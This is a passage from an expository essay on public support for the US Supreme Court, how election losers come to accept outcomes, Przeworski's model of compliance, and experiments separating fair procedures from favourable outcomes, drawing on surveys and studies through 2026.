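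But approval of the Supreme Court doesn't seem to depend only on how many of its rulings people agree with either. When Marquette asked the public about 13 recent decisions in July 2026, majorities agreed with 11 of them, but only 47% approved of the court. Charles Franklin, who directs the poll, told The Spokesman-Review that the public doesn't follow the court closely and notices only the big decisions. In the same poll, 58% thought the justices decide cases mainly on politics rather than the law. Someone who believes that has little reason to give the court credit for a welcome ruling, because the justices might have had a political motive for that one too.

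Democrats' view of the court has some basis in its record. *A decade-long longitudinal survey* (Jessee, Malhotra and Sen, 2022) asked Americans about the issues before the justices in three surveys over ten years and compared the answers with the rulings. Since 2020 the court has been much more conservative than the average American and close to the average Republican. Many people underestimated how conservative it had become. *Is the Supreme Court veering rightward?* (2026) repeated the comparison with later terms and found that the distance between the court and the public then grew and shrank between 2020 and 2025 under the same conservative majority. Democrats' approval in Gallup's polls did not recover when the distance shrank.

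Davis and Hitt (2026) call Democrats "chronic losers" at the Supreme Court in their short book *Supremely Polarizing*. They argue that Democrats lost trust in the Court because of a long run of defeats in prominent cases and three bitter confirmation fights that gave conservatives a 6–3 majority. A couple of victories won't undo that. Repeated defeats seem to matter in elections as well, since the gap between winners and losers in satisfaction with democracy has grown most in countries where governments seldom change.

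Still, Democrats' opinion of the court is not completely fixed. In Marquette's polls, their approval rose from 19% in February 2025 to 31% in March, stayed there in May, and fell to 18% in July. The 12-point rise is too large to dismiss and suggests that some Democrats would reconsider if the court gave them reason to, though their approval keeps returning to a low level.

Republicans may have reacted so strongly in 2026 because they had come to expect victories. Their 58% is close to their 56% average since 2000, and the 79% was the unusual figure.

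### Whether goodwill toward a court survives bad rulings

This would not worry scholars much if only specific support were changing. For decades the leading view was that Americans could dislike the court's decisions without questioning its authority. James Gibson and Gregory Caldeira explained this with positivity theory. According to the theory, people grow up learning that courts are fair and stand apart from politics. Whenever they pay attention to a court, even because of a ruling they hate, they see robes, formal language and a grand building that reinforce that lesson. Attention therefore builds diffuse support even when the ruling is unwelcome. Gibson (2024) restates the idea in *Losing Legitimacy*, noting that judicial decisions always come with these legitimizing symbols.

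James Gibson, Milton Lodge and Benjamin Woodson tested the effect of judicial symbols in a 2014 experiment on a nationally representative sample. Participants considered a Supreme Court decision they disagreed with, and some also saw images such as a robe, a gavel and the court building. Ordinarily, the more disappointed people were with the decision, the more willing they were to challenge it, but this link disappeared among those who had seen the images. The experiment is good evidence that court symbols can keep disappointment with a single ruling from making people more willing to challenge it, but it can't show whether the symbols would have the same effect on people whose side has been losing for ten years.

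The best evidence for positivity theory outside the laboratory comes from *Bush v. Gore*, the ruling that settled the 2000 election. Few decisions have had such an obvious partisan winner, yet Gibson, Caldeira and a colleague found that the ruling did little harm to Americans' view of the court's role. According to the theory, people's commitment to democratic values such as the rule of law restores the support lost after a disappointing ruling.

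Brandon Bartels and Christopher Johnston argued in 2013 that a court's legitimacy isn't protected from policy disagreement. In their model, as Davis and Hitt describe it, people judge how far the court's rulings are from their own ideology and update their trust in the institution accordingly. People on the losing side should therefore gradually conclude that the court has too much power.

Davis and Hitt take a position between these two, which they trace back to David Easton. Single rulings rarely damage diffuse support, but a long series of them can. A simple formula makes the disagreement clearer. Let legitimacy and satisfaction with the rulings both run from 0 to 1, and let *w* be the weight that people give to the latest year:

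*new legitimacy = (1 − w) × old legitimacy + w × satisfaction with this year's rulings*

In positivity theory, *w*, the weight of each year's satisfaction in a citizen's legitimacy score, is close to zero. Bartels and Johnston's argument implies that it is large enough to matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *w* is 0.05 and a citizen starts with a legitimacy score of 0.70. One bad year, with satisfaction at 0.20, lowers the score to 0.675, a change that would be hard to detect in a typical survey. Ten such years lower it to about 0.50. If bad years alternate with good ones at 0.80, the score after ten years is about 0.62.

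This is why Davis and Hitt aren't persuaded by experiments in which people read about one disappointing decision and go on supporting the court. Such an experiment would find almost nothing even if every ruling changed support slightly. The formula also shows why the makeup of the court matters. For much of the twentieth century, justices' votes were only loosely related to the party of the president who had appointed them, so each party won some important cases and lost others. Now the justices divide along party lines. In a string of recent cases, including the one that gave presidents immunity for official acts, every Republican appointee was on one side and every Democratic appointee was on the other.

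### What the 2022 abortion ruling changed

*Dobbs* was a hard test for positivity theory. It took away a right that had existed for half a century, and Gibson's data showed that 63% of the public disapproved of the ruling, according to the University of Virginia's law school.

Gibson had spent decades showing that the Supreme Court's legitimacy could withstand unpopular rulings, but his July 2022 survey, taken within weeks of the Dobbs abortion decision, found that this ruling had done real damage. WashU, his university, described the drop in public support as sizable and perhaps unprecedented. One survey taken so soon after the ruling couldn't show whether the damage lasted, so he ran another nationally representative survey in 2023. *Do the Effects of Unpopular Supreme Court Rulings Linger?* reports that the lost legitimacy had not come back, although Gibson saw signs that people's commitment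 to democratic values might be rebuilding it.

*Has the Supreme Court become just another political branch?* (Levendusky, Patterson and colleagues, 2024) tracks views of the court over time, using 18 national surveys going back to 2005 and a panel interviewed in eight rounds. The panel ran from the 2020 election through 2023, with about 1,200 eligible voters in each of Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *'Politicians in Robes'* (2024). For most of two decades, a person's party had only a weak effect on whether they thought the court legitimate, but in 2022 and 2023 the effect was strong. Democrats had become more likely to want the court to have less power and independence, and Republicans thought it more legitimate than before.

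Levendusky and colleagues also found that knowing about the court and valuing democracy no longer protected its standing as they once had. This is the most serious evidence against positivity theory, which attributes the court's protection to these two factors. Gibson's 2023 survey offers tentative evidence to the contrary. The two findings would be compatible if democratic values still help the court's standing, but no longer enough to offset Democrats' opinions of the rulings.

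In the Annenberg surveys, trust in the court fell from 68% in 2019 to 46% in 2022, so some of the fall may have come before *Dobbs*. Gallup's approval figures date the change more precisely. Approval was 58% in July 2020, 40% in September 2021 and 43% in July 2022, just after *Dobbs*, so overall approval had already dropped nine months before the decision. It changed little between 2021 and 2022 only because a rise among Republicans offset a fall among Democrats.

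Davis and Hitt have the most detailed record of legitimacy itself. They combined surveys from 2012 to the end of 2024 that asked people whether they agreed with the same six statements, such as that the court "gets too mixed up in politics", or that it might be better to do away with it if it made many unpopular decisions. They turned the answers into a legitimacy score from 0 to 1. Democrats and Republicans had nearly the same scores from 2012 to 2016, but by September 2020 Democrats scored 0.11 lower.

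Democrats' score then fell by 0.13 between September 2020 and May 2022, by which time a draft of *Dobbs* had leaked, and by another 0.07 when the court issued the final ruling in June. Part of the first drop could come from comparing surveys by different organisations. The second is firmer because it compares responses from the same panel. It was almost 15% of Democrats' remaining support, which implies a fall from roughly 0.47 to 0.40. Their score rebounded slightly but was still low in late 2024.

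These results fit accumulation better than the idea that one shocking case broke the court's reputation. They also contradict Levendusky, who told the Annenberg Center there was "no real evidence" of polarization before 2022. A gap of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1 is small, and Davis and Hitt rely on a single survey for 2020, so the dispute is about when the split began, not whether it exists.

Republicans in this panel did not rate the court as more legitimate after *Dobbs*, although conservatives had wanted the ruling for decades. Davis and Hitt expected at least a small increase and call its absence curious. Over the next two years, about three-quarters of the panel's members in each party lowered their ratings, mostly by modest amounts. Levendusky and colleagues found that Republicans did come to see the court as more legitimate, so the evidence is mixed for winners but consistent for losers.

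### Approval and the right to decide

The partisan gap could mean that Democrats dislike the court's work, or that they no longer accept its authority. The usual survey questions range from measuring the first to measuring the second. In September 2025 the parties were 65 points apart on approval and 58 points apart on trust in the judicial branch. A year earlier, the gaps were 57 and 47 points, according to Gallup's *Party Divisions in Views of Supreme Court Keep Ratings Low* (2024). Trust is therefore only a little less partisan than approval. But a person can distrust the present justices and still want a strong Supreme Court. Bartels and Kramon (2024) therefore class trust as specific support, and prefer to ask whether people support the court's power.

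The six statements about legitimacy measure more directly whether people accept the court's right to decide. If Republicans' score stayed level between 2020 and the leak, the partisan gap in legitimacy after *Dobbs* was about 0.11 + 0.13 + 0.07 − 0.03 = 0.28, where the last figure is a small and statistically insignificant drop among Republicans. In Davis and Hitt's 2023 survey, the gap in disapproval of the court was 0.38, also on a scale from 0 to 1. The legitimacy gap appears to be about three-quarters as large as the performance gap, though the comparison is loose because the scales measure different things and the surveys are a year apart. From 2012 to 2016 the legitimacy gap was close to zero, although in some of those years Democrats already approved of the court's work much more than Republicans did.

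Even this may overstate how many Democrats reject the court's authority. Two of the six statements are complaints that the court is mixed up in politics, and a Democrat could easily agree with them because of *Dobbs* without wanting to limit the justices' powers. Easton made the same objection to the earliest measure of diffuse support. Davis and Hitt also estimate that almost three-quarters of the party gap in legitimacy is due to party differences in other attitudes, such as disapproval of the court's performance and the belief that judges are just politicians. If so, much of the doubt about the court's right to decide comes from dislike of what it has decided. But they assume that disapproval lowers legitimacy, and some of the disapproval could instead result from seeing the court as less legitimate.

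The Pew Research Center (2026) asks the narrower question of whether the Supreme Court has too much power. The share who thought so rose from 30% in January 2022 to 45% that August, after *Dobbs*, but was back to 32% by July 2026. General opinion of the court did not recover in the same way. *Favorable views of Supreme Court remain near historic low* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 54% had a favourable view in January 2022, 48% that August and 45% in July 2026. Americans seem to have gone back to accepting the court's power, but they like the court less than before.

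That is encouraging for positivity theory, but some Democrats may have stopped objecting to the court's power because they hope the justices will use it against Trump. National totals can't settle this because they don't show which party's supporters changed their minds. If this explanation is right, even views about how much power a court should have depend partly on whom the court is likely to use it against.

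Approval and legitimacy diverged most clearly among Republicans in 2015. Their approval of the Supreme Court fell to 18% that year, but Davis and Hitt's data from July show only a small, though statistically significant, difference between the parties' legitimacy scores. Republicans had lost two major cases, but they had won others in the preceding years and could still expect to win again, which Democrats have had less reason to expect since 2020.

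Republicans' reaction in 2026 looks similar so far. Between September 2025 and September 2026, approval of the court fell from 42% to 34%, while the share of Americans with little or no trust in the judicial branch rose only from 51% to 54%. Democrats' trust was unchanged at 23% and independents' fell by two points, so Republicans' trust must have fallen too. If it had fallen by 21 points, as their approval of the court had by July, the national share with little or no trust would have risen about twice as much.

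## Whether losers stop accepting decisions or are only less satisfied

Republicans' approval of the Supreme Court fell sharply in 2026, but their trust in the judicial branch seems to have fallen much less. Election losers may also dislike an outcome without rejecting the institution that produced it. But much of the research treats losers' lower satisfaction with democracy as a sign that they are withdrawing their consent. In a working paper, Cruz (2026) sums up the usual reasoning, which is that democratic stability depends on losers accepting results and continuing to support the institutions, and that losers see democracy as less fair and less legitimate than winners do.

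Tomic and colleagues object that this confuses being dissatisfied with a result with refusing to accept it. A very dissatisfied voter can still accept the result, recognise the new government's right to carry out its policies, and obey them. Where power regularly changes hands, some voters are always disappointed, and Tomic and colleagues think this is harmless as long as the losers are not completely dissatisfied.

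Satisfaction can also rise for reasons that are bad for democracy. *Checks and balances and institutional gridlock* (Adıgüzel, 2025) combined cross-national data with a survey experiment in Turkey and found that effective checks on government lower satisfaction with democracy. Leaders who wanted to remove those checks won more support when they described them as obstacles to getting things done. A public could therefore become more satisfied while its government was removing the checks on its power.

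### Support for the rules after a win or a loss

Tomic and colleagues measured support for the rules separately from satisfaction, using surveys taken after 35 elections in 30 countries between 2016 and 2021. Respondents rated their satisfaction and said, on a scale from 1 to 5, how far they agreed with two statements. One was that a strong leader is good even if the leader "bends the rules to get things done". The other was that what the majority wants should always come first, even when it conflicts with minority rights. The researchers expected winners to agree more, because their own side would be using the extra power.

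Winners agreed only slightly more than losers. With party size held constant, the gap was about 0.06 points on each statement, compared with 0.19 for satisfaction. Without that control, all the gaps were larger (0.33 for satisfaction), but those on the two statements were still only about a third as large as the satisfaction gap. They were between 5% and 10% of a standard deviation.

Satisfaction was also almost uncorrelated with people's answers to the other two questions. For example, nonvoters were about as dissatisfied as losers, but they answered the questions about majority rule and strong leaders like winners.

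The gap in satisfaction between winners and losers widened with affective polarization, mostly because losers became less satisfied, but the gap in support for the rules did not. The most polarized winners and losers supported the rules about as much as the least polarized did. This surprised the researchers, who had expected hostility between parties to use up the goodwill that David Easton described and make people's support for the rules depend on who had won.

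The coalition announcement in New Zealand gave a similar result. National's voters became less satisfied when their party unexpectedly lost power, but their answers about majority rule and strong leaders did not change. Only the winners' answers changed. Labour voters became about a fifth of a standard deviation more willing to accept a leader who bends the rules, a shift not much smaller than the fall in satisfaction among National voters.

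The third study used Chile's 2021 presidential election, in which the left-wing candidate Gabriel Boric beat the right-wing candidate José Antonio Kast in a run-off. An online panel was answering questions before and after the result came in. The same people had answered an earlier round, so the researchers could measure how polarized each person was before the election affected them. Boric's voters came to trust the government more, by 0.63 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and Kast's voters did not change. Neither group significantly changed its views on majority rule, minority rights, or whether a strong leader should replace the National Assembly, regardless of how polarized its members were.

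Trust in government is an awkward comparison here because Boric's opponents led the government until he took office the following March. Some of the rise in trust among his voters may have reflected pleasure at the result or hope about the next government.

### What these questions measure

The questions measure winners' restraint better than losers' consent. A loser who disagrees that the majority should always prevail over minorities may just be defending minority rights, and can still think the new government won fairly and has the right to govern. None of the questions measured whether people accepted the result or would obey the new laws.

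Nadeau and Blais came closer to asking about consent after Canada's 1988 election, when they found a much larger gap over the government's right to go ahead with free trade. This is consistent with the small gaps in the newer study, because the size of the gap depends on how much losers are asked to accept. The Canadian question was about one disputed policy. Someone could deny that the election had given the government a mandate for free trade and still expect everyone to obey the resulting law.

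The statements about strong leaders and majorities are also abstract, so people can give a principled answer without giving anything up. To test whether respondents were hiding their real views, Tomic and colleagues compared people in five countries who had answered privately online with people who had spoken to an interviewer. The online respondents were not consistently more willing to endorse unlimited majority rule or a rule-bending leader.

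A more serious limit is that the researchers left out Turkey, India, Thailand and Hong Kong because experts rated their elections as too undemocratic. The choice makes sense, since winning and losing mean something different when an election isn't fair. But it removes some of the places where losers have the most reason to stop consenting and winners have the most power to abuse. The results are good evidence about the average voter in fairly healthy democracies, mainly in Europe and the Americas.

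### Making losers angrier

Losing might make some people angry enough to stop accepting the rules, even if most losers still accept them. Lawall, Michalaki and Tsakiris (2026) tested this in *Angry losers?* with two experiments on Americans whose party had just lost. The first had 705 participants after the 2022 midterms, when Democrats lost the House and Republicans failed to win the Senate. The second had 1,077 Democrats after the 2024 presidential election.

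Participants in the main groups read a realistic news article about the defeat that included angry or worried reactions from other citizens, then wrote about their own feelings. In 2022 the comparison group read and wrote about stadium licensing instead. In 2024 it read the same election news without the emotional reactions. Everyone then answered questions about political violence, such as whether it is ever acceptable to send threatening messages to the other party's leaders, and about democratic norms, such as whether their party should draw congressional districts to win as many seats as possible.

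The angry version made readers angrier about the result. In 2024, 54% of them felt very or extremely angry, compared with 44% of the comparison group. The worried version had no effect on worry that year, probably because about 70% of Democrats were already very worried. But neither version increased support for political violence or lowered support for democratic norms, even among strong partisans. The one exception was a small decline on one of the eight questions about norms in 2024.

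The experiments could reliably detect effects of about a fifth of a standard deviation, so they could have missed a smaller one. Because the comparison group had also lost the election, the experiments tested the effect of feeling a defeat more strongly, not the effect of losing. The articles didn't include a party leader claiming that the other side had stolen the election, and in 2024 the losing candidate had conceded promptly.

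These results fit the Super Bowl and *Lion King* studies, in which changing people's moods did not change their satisfaction with democracy. They also fit the 2018 experiment in which fraud claims lowered Republicans' confidence in elections without lowering support for democracy in general.

### When losers do refuse

Losers sometimes withhold consent. On 6 January 2021, supporters of Donald Trump broke into the US Capitol while Congress was counting the electoral votes that made Joe Biden president. On 8 January 2023, a week after Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva became president of Brazil, supporters of his defeated rival, Jair Bolsonaro, stormed the country's Congress, Supreme Court and presidential palace. Tomic and colleagues cite both attacks as reasons to study consent directly.

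The attacks are consistent with the surveys, because an attack needs very few people. About 74 million Americans voted for Trump in 2020. If one in 10,000 of them had been willing to take part in an attack, that would have been 7,400 people, more than entered the Capitol. A survey of 1,000 Trump voters would probably have included none of them. Average attitudes can stay the same while a small minority becomes dangerous, particularly when a leader tells them the election was a fraud.

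Brazil's next presidential election, in October 2026, was also disputed. Lula won the run-off with 51.79% of the vote against 48.21% for Flávio Bolsonaro, Jair's son, who had led in the first round. According to Xinhua's *Lula declares victory in Brazil's presidential runoff; Flavio Bolsonaro refuses to concede* (2026), Bolsonaro said it was "impossible" to recognise the result and called for its annulment. He could point to chaos at some polling places after a last-minute decision to extend voting by two hours, which PBS News' *Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results* (2026) describes. But such refusals are common in the region even after free and fair elections, according to Journal of Democracy's *Why Latin America’s Losers Won’t Concede* (2026).

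Flávio Bolsonaro's refusal to concede is more worrying because his father, Jair, went to jail for attempting a coup after his own defeat. Political Wire's *Flávio Bolsonaro Refuses to Concede to Lula* (2026) quotes the New York Times's view that Flávio's claims of foul play increased the risk of unrest.

In the United States, the 2026 midterms produced fewer such disputes than many people had feared. Election deniers had claimed for months, without evidence, that the vote would be rigged, but the day after the election they seemed to be accepting heavy defeats, according to Wired reporting quoted in Political Wire's *Election Deniers Not Contesting Their Massive Losses* (2026). However, the New York Times suggested that candidates might be failing to concede more often than ever, as Political Wire's *The Concession Call Is No Longer a Given* (2026) notes, though this was an impression rather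 than a count. *The Decline and Importance of Election Concessions* (Douglas, 2026) argues that Americans need to restore the custom of conceding.

Not calling to congratulate the winner is much less serious than attacking a legislature. A losing candidate who never calls but lets the winner take office has still consented in the way that matters most for stability. The congratulatory call may still be worth having, because American surveys on vote counts after 2020 and 2024 suggest that supporters pay attention to what their leaders say about a defeat.

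### Winners who let their own side overreach

Elected governments can damage democracy without the losers' help by weakening the courts, the press or the opposition. A government's own supporters are the voters best placed to stop it at the next election, and several studies have examined whether they would want to.

Mazepus and Toshkov (2022), in *Standing up for Democracy?*, analysed the answers of 48,563 people in 26 European countries in 2012. Supporters of losing parties placed more importance than supporters of winning parties did on courts being able to stop a government from exceeding its authority, and on the media and opposition being free to criticise it. This was true only of losers who felt close to their party, while those who had voted for a losing party without feeling close to it answered much like everybody else. Supporters of winning parties rated free and fair elections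 as more important than losers did.

People who care about courts and a free press may be more likely to vote for parties that lose, so the researchers also ran an experiment in Ukraine in 2020. Each of 577 people read about a government that had won a fair election and was changing how judges are appointed because, it said, the previous regime had chosen the current ones. The researchers varied whether the reader had supported the government's party, had opposed it, or didn't know which party it was. They also varied whether people's incomes had risen.

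Those who had opposed the party rated the reform and the government between half a point and one point lower on a seven-point scale, or about half a standard deviation. Supporters were more favourable than people who didn't know the party, but the difference was significant only for whether they would vote for it again. The reform was fairly popular overall, with an average acceptability rating of about 4.8. A growing economy made people more willing to accept the reform.

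The experiment mostly shows that losers became more suspicious, not that winners became more permissive. The researchers could not tell whether supporters would have liked the government even more without the reform, because every version of the story included it. Mazepus and Toshkov think losers have two roles in a democracy. They have to accept defeat, and they are the people most likely to object when the winners start removing limits on their own power.

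The gap was much larger in Ukraine than in the comparison of 35 elections, probably because the Ukrainian story was about a particular government. People who agree that judges should be independent can still disagree about whether a reform threatens that independence. They then have to guess the government's motives, and they are more likely to trust a party they voted for.

Şaşmaz, Yagci and Ziblatt (2022), in *How Voters Respond to Presidential Assaults on Checks and Balances*, tested more directly whether people choose rules according to who will benefit. In a 2017 referendum, Turkey abolished the post of prime minister and gave the president much more power. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan campaigned for the change, and the main opposition parties campaigned against it. A year later, the opposition seemed to have a real chance of winning the first election under the new system. A week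 before that election, the researchers gave voters different information about Erdoğan's chances and asked what they thought of the new presidency.

At least 10% of voters changed their position to suit their side's chances. Some opposition supporters who had rejected the powerful presidency began to support it when their own candidate seemed more likely to hold it. Government supporters also changed their minds, but to a different degree. The effect was larger among people who felt more distant from the other side and those who worried about how the economy would fare without Erdoğan. The researchers had given people only a small piece of information, and a change of this size can decide a close referendum.

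Some evidence suggests that people watch their own side more carefully than this. *Are Citizens Vigilant of Changing the Balance of Power*, a survey experiment in Poland, found that citizens are on the whole fairly alert to changes in checks and balances. Tomic and colleagues also think that where winners tolerate abuses, they probably cared less about democratic rules before they won. They cite a study of seven European countries in which supporters of populist, radical and nationalist right parties were the least likely to punish their own side for undemocratic behaviour, whether or not those parties had governed. If that is right, an election can give power to people who were already undemocratic, but it doesn't make them so.

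### Why losers obey at all

The political scientist Adam Przeworski explains compliance without assuming that losers approve of the result or think it was fair. In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, he imagines a country that chooses its government by tossing a coin. The winners take most of what there is to share, within constitutional limits, and must toss the coin again at the end of their term. A coin can't represent anyone's views or reward good government, but the losers may still accept the result because they might win the next toss. Even though they would gain more in the short run by rebelling, they would do better in the long run by waiting.

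A simple calculation shows when waiting is better. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose that being in power for one term is worth 1 to a party and being out of power is worth 0. The losers have a chance *p* of winning each later election. They also care less about the distant future, so each term counts for only a fraction *d* as much as the one before it. What they can expect from accepting the result is then:

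*dp + d²p + d³p + … = dp ÷ (1 − d)*

A losing party complies if it expects at least as much from waiting as from revolting. With *d* = 0.8 and a revolt worth 1, a party with a 40% chance of winning each election expects 0.32 ÷ 0.2 = 1.6 from waiting, so it complies. A party with a 10% chance expects 0.08 ÷ 0.2 = 0.4, so it revolts. The threshold for complying is a 25% chance.

The losers in this example get nothing from the current term, so they have good reason to be dissatisfied with it. They still comply, so a satisfaction gap is weak evidence about whether losers consent.

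The number of future elections matters as much as the chance of winning them. If the party with the 40% chance expected only one more election, waiting would be worth 0.32, and it would revolt. Waiting would be worth more than 1 only if the party expected at least five more elections. A government that seems likely to cancel or rig future elections therefore gives the losers a reason to fight now, even if it won the last election honestly.

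The chance also has to be real. A group that is always outvoted could fail this test even if officials counted every ballot correctly. Przeworski's historical evidence fits this. Democracies were more likely to fall when one party held more than two-thirds of the seats in the legislature, and they were most stable when the head of government changed every two to five years. These are correlations, and a party may dominate a legislature because it has already weakened its opponents. The satisfaction gap has also grown most where governments seldom change, so dissatisfaction may be a more serious warning sign there than elsewhere.

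Winners can keep a weak party in the system by limiting what it loses when out of power. Suppose the constitution protects the losers' rights and some of their interests, so that being out of power is worth 0.2 per term instead of 0. The party with the 10% chance then gets 0.2 in the current term and expects 0.28 from each later one, since 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. Waiting is worth 0.2 + 4 × 0.28 = 1.32, which is enough for the party to comply.

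Winners face a similar choice about whether to hold the next election. Przeworski argues that they may hold it, and may avoid taking too much, if they fear a rebellion and expect to win again later. This could explain the Turkish results, since people have less reason to limit a power they expect their own side to keep. Tomic and colleagues similarly suggest, as one explanation for the small gaps they found, that voters may support limits on power because they know they will lose some day. The other explanation is that people believe in the rules for their own sake, and surveys of countries where both sides can expect to win can't easily separate the two explanations.

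Przeworski doubts that a sense of duty explains much of why losers comply, and wrote in 1999 that he knew of no evidence that taking part in a vote makes people comply. The Canadian finding about politically active losers doesn't establish that participation has this effect, because active people may already have been more accepting.

The calculation depends on what losers believe their chances are. A leader who persuades them that the other side rigs every election lowers their estimate of *p* to almost zero, and revolt then looks better than waiting even though the elections haven't changed. Distrust of vote counts is therefore more dangerous than general dissatisfaction. Losers may still expect to win the next election if they think officials miscounted only one, but they have no reason to wait if they think officials will always miscount.

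An election also shows losers roughly how many people are on each side, which helps them judge their chances in a fight. Przeworski borrows Engels's description of ballots as "paper stones", but concedes that the comparison has weakened now that fighting depends more on professional armies than on numbers. He also found that no democracy had ever fallen in a country with an income per person above $6,055 in 1985 dollars, Argentina's level in 1976. In a more recent interview with Gultasli, *Professor Przeworski*, he said that Thailand was the only exception since then, at a slightly higher income. He sees no worldwide crisis of democracy, because about half of all voters are always dissatisfied and most of them still expect to win next time. But he thinks that democracy in the United States is truly in danger.

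He also describes a problem for losers whose government is slowly weakening democracy. If they resist early, they look undemocratic, because the government has just won an election. If they wait, the government may become too strong to resist, as he thinks happened in Venezuela and Turkey. In the calculation, the losers' chance of winning an election and the value of a revolt fall together. Suppose the chance drops from 40% to 10% while the value of revolt drops from 1 to 0.3. Waiting is now worth 0.4 instead of 1.6, still more than 0.3, so the losers go on complying. Their compliance would look like consent, even though they would be complying only because they had lost the means to resist.

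## Experiments that separate a fair procedure from a welcome result

Citizens who obey a government they voted against may think it won fairly, or they may have no better option. Researchers can't tell from elections how much the fairness of the procedure contributes to that obedience, because voters experience the procedure and the result together, as National's voters did in New Zealand.

In an experiment, researchers can change the two separately. They might tell half of the participants that voters made a decision in a referendum and the other half that officials made it. Within each half, some people hear that the decision went the way they wanted and the rest hear that it didn't. The average ratings of the four groups then fit this equation:

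*acceptance = a + p·F + o·W + i·F·W*

*F* is 1 for people who heard about the fairer procedure and 0 for the others, and *W* is 1 for winners and 0 for losers. The fairer procedure therefore raises losers' acceptance by *p*. The winner-loser gap is *o* under the less fair procedure and *o* + *i* under the fairer one, so the fairer procedure narrows the gap only if *i* is negative. If *i* is zero, the fairer procedure raises acceptance by the same amount for winners and losers, and the gap stays the same.

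### The claim that fair treatment softens a loss

According to procedural fairness theory, people accept decisions they dislike if they think the authority treated them fairly. The social psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler set out the evidence for this in a classic 1988 book. Researchers usually look for three qualities in a procedure: voice (the chance to give one's opinion before the decision), consistency (the absence of bias) and dignity (respectful treatment). People are thought to value fair treatment because they take it as a sign that the authority respects them and can be trusted. If so, a fair procedure gives even the losers something they value.

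The evidence is strongest for face-to-face encounters. Grimes (2005), in *Democracy's Infrastructure*, reviews two studies in which people rated the police or the courts before and after dealing with them. People who thought the process had been fair saw the authority as more legitimate, even after the researchers controlled for their earlier opinions and the outcome they received. She also describes an experiment in which participants watched films of a civil servant at an unemployment office who always refused to continue somebody's benefits. Participants judged both the process and the refusal more favourably when the civil servant followed the rules and responded to the applicant.

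Tyler and others also apply the theory to politics, and advise authorities to win acceptance by acting in ways people will see as fair. But few citizens ever deal with a legislature directly, and most of the evidence about distant institutions is correlational. Americans who think the Supreme Court follows fair procedures are more willing to accept its rulings, but they may think its procedures are fair because they already respect it. James Gibson and Tyler disagreed about this around 1990, using the same panel data. Gibson found that perceived fairness had no effect on compliance. Tyler and Kenneth Rasinski found an indirect effect, in which people who thought the court was fair saw it as more legitimate, and this made them comply. Gibson replied that no one could tell from the data whether judgments of fairness or of legitimacy came first.

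### Four paths to accepting a decision

In 2009, four Swedish researchers reviewed 500 articles on procedural fairness and found that only 52 reported experiments that changed the actual procedure. Only three of those measured whether people accepted the decision. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues responded in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2016) with 27 experiments of their own and a 28th on a national sample.

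They kept two measures apart that other researchers often merge. One is judged fairness, meaning how fair people think matters were when the decision was made. The other is decision acceptance, which they measured by asking people how willing they were to accept and comply with the decision. Participants answered both questions on seven-point scales, which the researchers converted to run from 0 to 1. Their model connects these measures to the procedure and the outcome by four paths:

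| Path | Cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | The actual procedure | Judged fairness |
| B | Judged fairness | Decision acceptance |
| C | Outcome favorability | Judged fairness |
| D | Outcome favorability | Decision acceptance, directly |

According to the theory, a procedure affects acceptance only by changing how fair people think it is. Its effect should therefore be A × B, where A is the procedure's effect on perceived fairness and B is the effect of perceived fairness on acceptance. Getting the wanted decision affects acceptance both through perceived fairness (C × B) and directly (D), so its total effect is C × B + D. Earlier researchers had mostly estimated only A or only B. Each can look substantial while their product is small. If A is 0.3 and B is 0.4, the procedure changes acceptance by only 0.12.

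Eighteen of the experiments used vignettes, or short invented scenarios. In most of them, participants said whether they supported a ban on religious symbols in local schools, then read that citizens in a referendum, elected councillors or expert administrators had decided for or against it. Most participants were high school students, and the researchers recruited some of the adults among travellers at Gothenburg's central station.

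The other nine experiments used real decisions. The researchers gave high school classes an average of $290 each to either donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a celebration. They randomly assigned how each class would decide, for example by a vote of all the students or a decision by a representative. Some experiments compared better and worse versions of one procedure, such as a vote with and without a discussion first.

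In all 27 experiments, getting the wanted decision raised acceptance more than the procedure did. The outcome effect was statistically significant in every experiment, and the procedure effect in seven. A simple average of the 27 estimates is 0.33 for the outcome and 0.04 for the procedure, or about two points and a quarter of a point on the original seven-point scale. Esaiasson and colleagues describe the outcome effect as consistently about twice as strong, but their figures suggest a much larger difference, because the ratio was below 2.5 in only three experiments.

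The strongest procedure tested was a direct vote by everyone, which most governments can rarely use. Acceptance seldom depended on whether experts or elected representatives made the decision.

### The national sample, step by step

The 28th experiment is the best single test, because it used a random sample of 1,001 Swedish adults and a question that was dividing the country, whether towns should be able to ban begging. Participants read that either a local referendum or the municipal council had made the decision. The estimates for the four paths were:

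*A = 0.123, B = 0.467, C = 0.258, D = 0.295*

Holding a referendum raised judged fairness by 0.123, which the theory predicts should raise acceptance by 0.057. But the referendum also had a slightly negative direct effect on acceptance, −0.034, so its total effect was about 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. Getting the decision they wanted raised people's acceptance by 0.121 through judged fairness and by 0.416 in total. On the seven-point scale, the total effect of getting the decision they wanted was about two and a half points, compared with about a seventh of a point for the referendum.

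The indirect figures are less secure than the totals because only the indirect figures depend on B. B is partly an assumption because the researchers could randomly assign procedures and decisions but not people's judgments of fairness. They acknowledge that people who have already accepted a decision may call the process fair to justify themselves.

People in the experiments also judged a procedure as fairer when they got the decision they wanted. This effect was significant in 25 of the 27 main experiments, although winners and losers had read about or taken part in the same procedures. On average, getting the wanted decision raised judged fairness by 0.23, and the better procedure raised it by 0.12.

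Motivated reasoning is the usual explanation, and it probably accounts for much of the effect. But some of the effect could be reasonable, as it could be when American voters treat a result as evidence about the count. A participant who finds the arguments against a ban overwhelming may conclude from the ban that nobody listened to those arguments. The vignettes include little about how the decision-makers weighed the arguments, so participants have to guess.

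### Why the two measures must be kept apart

Eight of the experiments compared a direct vote with a decision by experts. The average effect on judged fairness was 0.23 for the vote and 0.25 for the wanted outcome. The average effect on acceptance of the decision was 0.06 for the vote and 0.34 for the wanted outcome. People thought the vote was fairer, but this hardly made them more willing to accept the decision.

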